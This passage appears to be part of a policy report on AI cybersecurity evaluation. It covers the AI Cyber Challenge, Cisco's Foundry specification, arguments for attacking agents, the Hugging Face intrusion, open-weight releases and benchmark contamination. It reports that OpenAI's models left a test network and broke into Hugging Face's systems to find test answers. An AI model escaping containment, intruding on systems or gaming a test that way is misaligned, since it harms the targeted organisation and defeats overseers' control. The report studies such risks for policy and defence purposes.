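The US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. CSIS supports the order but wants the government to publish its criteria, its procedures and the reasons for its decisions. The two are compatible if the government keeps the test tasks secret but publishes how it tests and what follows from each result. CSIS also wants academics and non-profit groups to review models after release, and a new research organisation to study the weights and training data in a protected setting. Outsiders could then examine a model in depth without its developer publishing the weights. Published tests may stop being valid once models can train on them, which is a problem of benchmark design.

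### How a scanning and repair tool works

Many security teams have asked a model to find the bugs in a code repository. According to Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation*, the result is usually a long list of flaws, some real and some invented, with no indication of what the model missed. A scanning and repair tool divides the work into steps and checks the result of each.

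The best-documented examples are the seven systems that reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared the code of all seven. Designs varied, but a tool of this kind would handle the flawed image-decoding library from the earlier example roughly as follows:

1. It maps the code. It builds an index of the functions and how they connect, so that an agent can look up the part that reads image sizes without going through the whole library. It may cover all the code or only a recent change.
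2. It models the threats. It looks for places where data from outside enters the library and for risky operations that this data could reach, such as copying an image into a block of memory. Most of the finalists combined a language model with static analysis (software that examines code without running it) to list candidate flaws, then filtered the list.
3. It runs agents that try to trigger each candidate. Some agents reason from the code to a particular malformed image. Others help a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Five of the seven teams used both methods and let them share results, so that an agent's near miss could become a starting point for the fuzzer.
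4. It reproduces the flaw by running the malformed image again and recording the crash.
5. It removes duplicates, because hundreds of different images may crash the library at the same line. All the teams compared technical traces of the crashes, and two also asked a language model to group those with the same cause.
6. It proposes a patch. Four teams had their systems diagnose the cause separately before writing the fix. The winning system had eight different patching agents and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch.
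7. It tests the patch. It rebuilds the library, tries the malformed image again and usually runs the project's own tests to check that everything else still works. If anything fails, it goes back to the previous step with the error message. A patch may stop one bad image and miss others, so most systems then tried a wider set of crashing inputs, and two also ran a fuzzer on the repaired version.

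Duplicate reports burden the people who receive them. One finalist's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, and its system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and little else. A volunteer maintainer who received them all would have been better off with no tool.

Much of this tooling is ordinary software around the model, so people can share it without sharing the model. A good tool can also make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings. Aspen Digital (2026), a policy programme, reports that Niels Provos used a harness with two commercially available Claude models to replicate findings from Mythos.

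### What the AI Cyber Challenge produced

The challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and narrowed 42 teams to seven. In the final, their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organisers planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them by hand, so that models couldn't have seen them in training.

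DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%) in the final, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. In the final they also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

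DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the average cost at about $152 per task. This covers one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on someone else's report or a bundle linking these together, so it is not the full cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That figure includes duplicated work, since the seven teams were often looking for the same flaws. The second-placed team, the security firm Trail of Bits, spent less per flaw. Its *DARPA AI Cyber Challenge* reports 28 flaws at $181 per point, which with its final score of 219 comes to about $1,400 per flaw, including the patches. That is cheap by the standards of bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

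The results are better evidence about planted flaws than about real ones. All 11 patches for real flaws were in Java projects. The competitors patched none of the six real flaws in C projects. Much of the software that other software depends on, including the Linux kernel, is written in C.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the rules required finalists to publish their systems. DARPA then offered further prizes for using them on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. That is far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws Glasswing's first partners reported, but the teams had older systems and much less money, and anyone can run what they built.

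The main argument for publishing tools is that they improve when many people test them. The competition supports this, because the most damaging failures had little to do with AI. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to stability, though some of them work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team. That team, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than second-placed Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working throughout. The systems built by Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori probably stalled on a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori would still have come second without a penalty for inaccuracy, which it received because fewer than a third of its patch submissions were correct. Anyone building a new tool can now read the code and avoid these mistakes. Trail of Bits has also reworked its system, Buttercup, so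 that individuals can run it.

But few of the organisations that most need such tools have adopted them. Theori said it had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the system would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success in a project with the US health department, which has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

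### Cisco's blueprint

Tarre (2026) reported in May, in *Cisco open-sources Foundry Security Spec for AI testing*, that the networking equipment maker had published a specification for a scanning system without the code of its own system. Cisco said its code was too closely tied to its own infrastructure to run anywhere else. Users give the specification to a coding agent, which builds a version for their own systems and choice of model.

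The specification has eight core agent roles, including an Indexer, a Detector, a Triager and a Validator, and about 130 requirements, each with a reason. It also has eleven rules the builder must never break, all of which come from failures in Cisco's own work. For example, a scan is complete only when it has covered the minimum the operator set and further searching yields too little to justify the cost.

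Foundry also lets users benefit from what others find. The system scans code with a shared collection of detection rules, called CodeGuard, while other agents explore more freely. If an exploring agent at a bank confirms a flaw that no rule covers, the system records the gap, and someone can write a general rule for it and add it to the collection. A hospital's next scan can then catch the same kind of flaw, and a programmer's coding assistant can use the rule to avoid writing it. This is a good reason to expect a public tool to improve faster than a private one, but Cisco's announcement gives no figures for flaws found or false alarms, so the benefit is still unproven.

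Cisco is also one of Glasswing's original partners. It uses a restricted model and publishes its method for using such models, which shows that public tools and restricted release can coexist.

Foundry is a blueprint, so each organisation still has to build the system and judge the results. Aspen Digital wants the US government to publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses for defenders. It warns that handing out tools without the capacity to check their findings would only produce noise, so it wants the catalogue to come with training and worked examples on real code.

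### Teaching agents to hack

Companies have long paid for penetration testing of their own systems. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should adopt the same practice and build agents that attack, instead of focusing only on making models refuse.

Their argument begins with the cost of an attack. A sophisticated exploit used to take a lot of skilled work, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. A small company with unusual software was fairly safe because it wasn't worth a tailored attack. An AI agent makes each extra attempt cheap. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $1,000. The attacker profits if more than one attempt in 500 succeeds, so an agent that fails 99% of the time would still bring in, on average, five times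 what it costs.

Zhuo and colleagues then argue that existing safeguards won't stop this. Developers can remove exploits from the training data, but a model that reasons well about code can devise attacks it has never read. They can train the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can undo that training at low cost. They can filter requests and answers, but an attacker can divide the work into steps that look harmless. They can restrict access, but that stops working once a similar model leaks or someone else builds one. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that attacks by AI agents are inevitable. Defenders who only look for flaws will struggle to predict which ones attackers can use, but they can find out by running their own attacking agents on copies of their systems.

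They make three proposals:

- Researchers should build benchmarks that cover a whole attack, including steps that existing tests leave out, such as combining several exploits.
- Developers should train agents in simulated networks, where success is easy to measure, instead of guiding a general model through a fixed sequence of steps.
- Developers should keep attacking agents inside isolated, audited test networks and release them in stages according to measured ability. What these agents learn should go into separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, which developers can release openly.

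Despite its title, the paper favours restricting the most dangerous agents. It supports better benchmarks and open defensive tools, but not publishing everything. OpenAI has since done something similar to the second proposal by training models specially for exploits and limiting access to verified users.

Attack and defence are hard to separate. An agent that finds and diagnoses flaws already does much of an attacker's work, even if it refuses to write the exploit. The plan also relies on test networks that agents can't leave. OpenAI believed it had such a network in July 2026, but its models got out and broke into Hugging Face.

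Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may not adopt agents that are costly and prone to failure. They reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable and still made money. The objection has weakened since the paper appeared in February, because in July the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. This one case shows that some criminals are willing to try such agents, though not that they use them widely.

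### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face hosts open models and datasets, so it had a stake in the debate before the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that its security team also used AI, in a monitoring system that helped detect the attack. The team then had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

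The team first gave this work to leading hosted models. Because the records contained real attack commands, the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, this let the team finish in hours work that usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the attack records and the credentials mentioned in them inside the company.

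Hugging Face published this account before anyone knew who was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, and it brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme.

That step addresses the refusals, one of the two problems Hugging Face had. Verified access could have prevented them if the company had arranged it beforehand, but few organisations can arrange it during an attack. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, while Anthropic's target for approving access to even its lowest tier, introduced three months later, is two days.

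Confidentiality remains a problem even with verified access. A company that uses a hosted model has to send its attack records to the provider, and both OpenAI and Anthropic generally want to retain data from users of their more permissive models. An organisation that can't accept this needs a model it can run itself. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

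David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). American developers could address that complaint with more precise filters or faster verification, without publishing any weights. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" and are the fastest way to equip everyone, not just the biggest companies. He has first-hand experience of the problem, but his business is built around open models.

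The episode is strong evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but weak evidence that developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for the job, and investigating an attack may require less skill than inventing one. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

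### Why some defenders want the weights

A broader argument for publishing weights is that there are too many defenders to vet. Anthropic itself estimates that there are hundreds of thousands. The paperwork alone could be managed, since 80 reviewers who each checked ten applicants a day could get through 200,000 in a year. It is harder to judge applicants with little to show, such as an unpaid maintainer or a researcher in a country where the developer can't check records. Wider access also lets in more attackers, so a scheme that reaches nearly every defender loses much of the reason for vetting anyone.

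Another argument is that nobody can take a published model away from its users. When US export controls applied to Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in June 2026, defenders who relied on those models had to do without them. Aspen Digital notes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to leading models, whether through government action or a developer's own restrictions. A hospital or power company can depend on open weights because they can't be recalled, the same property that critics regard as their main danger.

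Advocates also argue that restrictions only work for a while. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote in CyberScoop (*Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, 2026) that access limits "can only ever be a temporary solution", because other companies soon catch up and some publish their weights. Ji and Lohn want the government to invest in defence, because many of the most urgent repairs have nothing to do with AI. Someone has to check that patches work and install them on fragile systems that must never stop running. They do not conclude that American developers should publish their weights too.

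Anthropic and OpenAI also accept that restrictions are temporary, since they justify them as a head start before rivals catch up. They disagree with advocates of open weights about whether the time gained is worth leaving other defenders without the model. The answer depends partly on how far open models lag behind restricted ones.

### What attackers gain from openness

Attackers can download open evaluations and tools too, which is the obvious objection to releasing them. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that tools offering defenders a significant opportunity could also give attackers an advantage if they can get the same data.

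This applies to public tools as well as public weights. If a better harness helps a defender get more out of an ordinary model, it can do the same for a criminal with an open-weight one. Publishing tools is compatible with restricted release, but it may reduce the head start that restriction is meant to provide.

One reply is that defenders gain more from the same tool. They have permission to test their own systems, and for private software they have the source code, which attackers usually lack. Writing and testing patches is also far more useful to them than to attackers. Aspen Digital adds that defenders have more people and computing power, but acknowledges that these advantages don't automatically improve security. A small water company with an old control system and no security staff may gain nothing from a public scanner, while an attacker can use it immediately. The reply is therefore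 much stronger for a widely used library with active maintainers than for the water company.

Publishing weights is also risky because the developer may misjudge the model. Suppose it tests a model in January with a simple harness, finds little danger and publishes the weights. In June someone builds a better harness, and the model begins to write working exploits. If the developer had only hosted the model, it could tighten the safeguards that day, but with the weights public it can only warn people.

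Advocates of open weights reply that a new release should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers can already get. Attackers who can download GLM-5.2 gain little from another model of the same ability, while defenders gain an alternative that they may trust more. This is a good argument for publishing models that trail the best ones. It doesn't work for the first model to reach a new level of ability, because publishing its weights would immediately give attackers an ability they didn't have. A developer that accepts this reasoning could restrict a model at first and publish its weights once comparable models are freely available.

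Cisco tried a middle course in July 2026, when it released Antares, a family of small open-weight models that search code for flaws, to verified defenders. They can run the models privately and keep them during an emergency. But Cisco can't recall their copies, so verifying recipients slows the models' spread without guaranteeing that it stops.

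## Whether public evaluations can be both valid and safe

A public evaluation is valid if it measures the ability its designers intended it to, and safe if publishing it gives attackers little help. These aims conflict because outsiders need a test's tasks, answers and grading code to check it, but the same material can end up in a model's training data or teach someone how to carry out an attack.

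### A common format for cyber tests

Two scores are comparable only if the models faced the same task under the same conditions. Teams that built cyber tests used to write new code for each test to create the isolated machines, connect the agent to a model and start the run. Other teams then struggled to understand or repeat the results. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber*, an open-source Python package, replaces much of this code with two configuration files.

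One file describes the evaluation and the other describes the machines and networks it needs. Suppose a university turns the flawed image-decoding library from the earlier example into a test. A second university can use the same two files to test a different model. It can also change only the agent's instructions or tools, to see how much each contributes to the score. The package encourages designers to check that every task has a solution, because otherwise a score of zero may only mean that a server failed to start. The institute has used it for tests ranging from capture-the-flag exercises to simulated corporate networks and critical infrastructure.

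A shared format removes accidental differences between tests. But testers still choose how many attempts a model gets, how long each attempt can last and which harness it uses, so two laboratories can run the same test files and report very different scores.

### Attempts and budgets

Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, across all tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 20% chance on each attempt therefore has a 59% chance of solving the task within four attempts and a 99% chance within twenty.

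Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so retries help less than the formula predicts. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best pass@1, at 67.1%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@4 would have been about 99%. Its actual pass@4 was 79.2%, because it solved 132 tasks on every attempt and never solved 52.

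The choice of measure can also change the ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on pass@1 (64.2% to 57.6%) but slightly lower on pass@4 (72.8% to 73.6%). Astra was more consistent, so it gained less from retries than DeepSeek, which passed some attempts and failed others on 92 tasks.

An attacker usually knows at once whether an exploit has worked and can try again, unless the failed attempt crashes the target or raises an alarm. Pass@k therefore reflects the threat more closely than pass@1. A defender with four candidate patches still has to work out which one is right, so pass@1 is the better guide for defence unless the defender has a reliable way to test patches.

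The time limit and token budget matter as much as the number of attempts. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) allowed two hours per task. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 55 minutes when it succeeded and 102 minutes over all 898 tasks, so its failures averaged about 112 minutes. The limit probably cut many of them short, so its total of 157 solved tasks may understate what it could do with more time. GPT-5.5's failures averaged about 73 minutes, so a longer limit would probably have helped it less. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average and solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Opus 4.7's low score may therefore reflect a tendency to stop early rather than a lack of skill.

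Outsiders also need money to check such results. Running GPT-5.5 once on every ExploitGym task costs about $31,000, an average of $34.55 per task. Four attempts at every CWE-bench task with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $1,850.

### When the answers are in the training data

The best-documented case of contamination is a benchmark of ordinary programming, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers filter an older one, and developers widely quoted their scores on it. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

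OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks in the set. For every task, GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to question each model. Each of the three could reproduce the official fix or word-for-word details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

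OpenAI also examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one test required a function name that was not in the problem report. The faulty problems are about 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that were hard for models.

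The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires an unguessable name, a model that remembers the fix will pass, while one that reasons well but has never seen the problem will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one included an option from a later version of the software. If the faulty problems can't be solved without such knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so some of the latest progress may have come from memory. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

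The answers to many security tests are public because the tests use CVEs whose patches anyone can read. An agent with internet access can look for answers during the test, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to do so. Designers can reduce the risk by password-protecting their files or adding a marker string so that developers know to leave the files out of training data. Marker strings work only if developers look for them, and neither measure removes copies already in circulation.

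### When the hardest tasks are too easy

A test can measure a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

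By 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end was so uncertain because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. In May METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. With so few, one faulty task can noticeably move the estimate.

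As a test approaches saturation, its results also depend more on how the testers analyse them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The correction lowered some recent results by up to 20%.

METR has since replaced the suite that the 16-hour notice described. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Such tasks take longer to saturate, but people have to grade them, so outsiders cannot repeat the test just by running a program. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still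 describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a given level, which may be enough to justify restricting it. But a developer that wants to release the model to everyone needs evidence that it falls short of the next level, which a saturated test cannot provide.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Some test material would help attackers even if no model ever trained on it. A task that requires an exploit for an unpatched flaw reveals the flaw to every reader, and a reference solution gives them the exploit. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, faces this problem because its agents attack real phones, routers and databases. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a model combined several flaws in a mobile device and reached private information without permission. Irregular is reporting the newly found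 flaws to the affected companies. If it published a record of the successful runs before the flaws were fixed, it would be distributing working attacks.

A test of known flaws is less dangerous because patches already exist, although many machines won't have them. But someone could use a public attack test with automatic grading to train an open-weight model to attack better, even if the test contains no exploits. The grader detects when an exploit has worked, which provides the signal that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) needs.

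CWE-bench avoids much of this danger by planting new flaws in copies of open-source projects. An exploit for a planted flaw does not work on the real software, and nobody runs the altered copies. However, planted flaws may differ from the ones programmers introduce by accident.

Biology tests can be harder to publish. To measure whether a model can help with dangerous work, a test might include a question about why a laboratory procedure for growing a virus failed. Together with its correct answer, that question is also troubleshooting advice, and a few hundred like it could serve as a manual. Software patches eventually make most exploits useless, but advice on growing a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. A designer may therefore never be able to publish the questions, only the topics, the grading method and the scores.

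### What to publish and what to hold back

Collinear AI, where Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues work, built CWE-bench and made part of it public. Anyone can download 100 of its tasks, with the grading code, reference patches and records of every attempt, and can report a task that seems wrong. The other 150 tasks are held out, though outsiders can have an agent evaluated on them on request. Outsiders can therefore inspect the method on the public tasks but must trust the company about the rest.

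A split also gives a way to detect contamination. Suppose a new model solves 70% of the 100 public tasks and 50% of the 150 held-out ones. If we treat each task as one independent pass or fail, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.061

The gap of 20 percentage points is therefore about 3.3 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in a thousand tests. But this suggests contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. If the public tasks were easier, a model that had never seen them would show the same gap. A tester can check this by running models from before the tasks were published. If those models also score 20 points higher on the public set, the public tasks are easier. If they score about the same on both sets, the new model has probably seen the answers.

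The first CWE-bench results provide this baseline. The eleven agents' public and held-out scores differed by 2.7 points on average, but in both directions, so the average score was less than one point higher on the public tasks. The largest gap, 7.8 points for Hy4 Preview, is about 1.2 standard errors by the same formula. The two sets contain different mixes of flaws. Cryptography, one of the easier categories, accounts for 16% of the public tasks and 8% of the held-out ones, but authentication, one of the hardest, is also more common in the public set. These differences roughly cancelled out for these agents, but they might not for a future model that is unusually good at cryptography.

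Testing a hosted model can also leak held-out tasks, because every task is sent to the developer's servers. When METR tests open-weight models through a hosting company, it protects its private tasks by requiring that the company keep no record of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic generally insist on keeping records of requests from users of their most permissive models. Outside testers may therefore have to show a developer their private tasks to test its restricted model.

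A wholly private test offers better protection against contamination but gives outsiders less to check. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* publishes its method but keeps all its scenarios secret to prevent contamination, not because Irregular considers them too dangerous to publish. Irregular maps the decisions attackers faced in real break-ins and builds a new environment with similar choices. It tests single skills, then sequences of steps, then whole campaigns against simulated companies, with monitoring tools and simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them. This can reveal that a model handles each step well but loses track of the campaign. Irregular acknowledges that the simulations are still artificial and that it measures accumulated errors only coarsely.

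FrontierCyber is more realistic because it uses actual devices and software. Each challenge fixes the system, the goal and the starting position, but the model must work out how to break in. A model that succeeds finds a hidden code. Irregular also places markers that show partial progress, such as a phone app with a unique name. If a model that should see only the browser mentions the app, it has probably got past a barrier.

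This realism makes scores harder to compare. Nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, so Irregular estimates its difficulty and adjusts the estimate after seeing how models perform. The systems also change as vendors patch them and researchers publish flaws. A model tested in September may do better than one tested in June only because someone published a useful flaw in July. Irregular therefore compares models only if they were tested on the same version of the test at the same time.

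Irregular has a commercial interest in persuading developers that older public tests are no longer enough, and it says that CyScenarioBench is already used to test some leading models. METR's experience supports the claim that older tests are saturated, but not the claim that Irregular's tests are better. CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber were released with descriptions of their designs and a few examples, but without scores for named models.

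A test can stay secret and still produce informative public results. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. They reported how many it solved at each level of difficulty, including 4 of the 8 easy challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Those results are out of date, but they showed readers the limits of the model's ability without revealing any of the tasks. The US government could report results from its classified process in the same way.

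Publishing only some of a test's tasks suits skills that designers can test with planted flaws. Outsiders can examine the grading, and scores on the private tasks show when the public ones have stopped being reliable. Tests on live systems have to stay private at least until vendors have fixed the flaws the models find. Validity and safety conflict most in the hardest tasks on real systems, which are both the most useful for measuring a new model and the most dangerous to publish.

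### Tests of attack and tests of defence

Most established cyber tests measure attack skills. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) compares its test with ten earlier ones, six of which measure skills such as breaking into systems or finding and exploiting flaws. Attack is easier to grade because a captured file or a crashed program proves success. A patch is harder to grade because it may block one exploit but leave a variant open, or stop the attack by disabling the feature. If developers measure only attack, every improvement looks like a reason to restrict a model, even when it helps defenders more than attackers.

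Three tests from 2026 show the difference:

| Test | Builder | What the agent must do | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Four academic institutions, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 898 tasks | 17% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CWE-bench | Collinear AI | Find and repair flaws without being told where they are | 250 tasks | 67% pass@1 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
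| SecRespond | Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Investigate a compromised machine and plan the repair | 10 machines, 280 checkpoints | 72% of checkpoint credit (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The percentages do not show that models are better at defence than at attack, since the tasks, the models and the grading all differ.

ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw, so it measures exploitation rather than discovery. The agent succeeds if it retrieves a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorised code. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects successes that used an easier flaw or copied a public exploit. The tasks cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview did better overall, but it exploited 12 kernel flaws while GPT-5.5 exploited 22.

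Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models that ExploitGym ranks. Academics designed the test and its methods, while the companies commented on the design, provided access and helped run some of the experiments. Nobody could have tested Mythos Preview without their help, but its results depend partly on the company that restricts access to it.

CWE-bench is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software weakness types. Its tasks cover 185 of these types in eight programming languages. The agent receives a software project and a description of the threats to it, and has an hour to find and fix the flaw without internet access. In a file server, for example, several functions might let an outsider read files beyond the shared folder. The agent has to repair them all and keep downloads working. Its patch passes only if it blocks the testers' exploits and the project's ordinary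 features still work.

AI judges and human reviewers examined the grading code during its development to avoid the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. They replaced checks that required one particular repair with checks of how the software behaves, and added more attacks to catch incomplete repairs. The code also rejects the project's published fix for its older, real flaw, so a model gets no credit for reproducing a memorised patch.

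The top four agents were within three points of each other on pass@1, but they solved different tasks. The top three together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, compared with 198 for the best one alone, so a defensive tool may gain from combining models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 57.6% of tasks on the first attempt at $0.04 per attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% at $1.85, so the cheaper model may be the better choice for routine scans of large amounts of code. This supports the case for public defensive tools, since much repair work does not require the strongest model.

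CWE-bench counts an attempt as a failure if the model's safety filter refuses the task. This is fair to a defender, who gets no patch either way, but a low score can then reflect strict safeguards as well as weak ability. The test covers only about a fifth of the catalogue, and access control, the rules about who may see or do what, is among the areas it covers least.

SecRespond, from July 2026, starts after an attack has succeeded, as Hugging Face's investigation did. Its designers broke into ten cloud machines over real network connections and saved a copy of each disk. For each machine, the agent gets the disk copy along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It must explain how the intruder got in, what they left behind and how to repair the machine.

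None of the 23 models found everything and planned a complete repair on any of the ten machines. All were better at detecting problems than at planning repairs, and GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, at 34.7 percentage points. On average the models earned 75.4% of the credit for identifying the intrusion but only 58.8% for finding the mechanisms that would let the intruder return. They tended to follow the alerts and apply the first obvious fix, without searching the disk for what the alerts had missed. A company that relied on such an agent might declare an incident over while the attacker still had a way back in.

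These scores are less certain than those from CWE-bench because language models graded the reports. Three models judged each one to reduce individual bias. However, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed with each other but not with tests that ran the code. Alibaba sells cloud hosting and develops its own models, so it has an interest in both the subject and the ranking. It based the scenarios on 372 real break-ins at cloud machines, which makes them realistic for that market. Eight of the ten attacks hijack the machine's computing power, typically to mine cryptocurrency, so the test shows less about espionage or sabotage.

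### From capability to risk

These tests measure what a model can do, but a developer has to estimate how much harm releasing it would cause. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers often treat capability as evidence of that harm. A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability score helps estimate only part of the frequency. Criminals also have to want to use the model, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, spares them from learning difficult skills or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the criminals are and whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible.

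Phishing is one example. Studies had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count of phishing attacks fell sharply that spring, after a service that gave away web addresses closed. Criminals may have been short of addresses rather than well-written emails. If so, the tests measured a real ability that made little difference to the number of attacks.

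Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, wrote in January 2025, before models could do much of what ExploitGym measures. The low adoption they described is weak evidence about 2026, when Sysdig reported a ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. Their distinction between capability and risk still holds, but a score can also understate the risk if attackers build a better harness than the testers used.

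Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose measuring how much a model reduces the resources needed for an attack, particularly at the stages that hold attackers back. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours: one to write a deceptive email, 30 to develop an exploit and nine to move through the victim's network. A model that writes the email instantly saves 2.5% of the time, while one that cuts exploit development by 90% saves 27 hours, or about two-thirds. A test of email writing might give the first model a perfect score, but the second would do more to increase the number of attacks a criminal could carry out. To find these bottlenecks, the researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, data from real break-ins and interviews with experts.

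To inform a decision about release, a test would need to add several things to a success rate:

- A comparison with what the same attacker could do using ordinary tools or models that are already public, including the time, money and skill required.
- Targets with normal protections and active defenders, because a model that succeeds on an undefended system may trigger an alarm on a real one. ExploitGym can switch several protections on, but few cyber ranges include people who respond.
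- Evidence about which attackers would adopt the model, which has to come from investigations of real attacks.
- An estimate of the damage, including how many systems share the flaw and how quickly their owners can repair them.
- A measurement of how much the same model helps defenders, under the same limits on time and money.

Benchmark designers can supply the first two and the last. The other two depend on information that security companies, software vendors and governments hold, much of it confidential. Even if a developer published all its test results, outsiders could not check its risk estimate unless it also published its assumptions about attackers and damage.

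## Whether evaluation and tool building delay releases

A developer that waited for every useful test and tool would release its models later. Three kinds of work could hold up a release:
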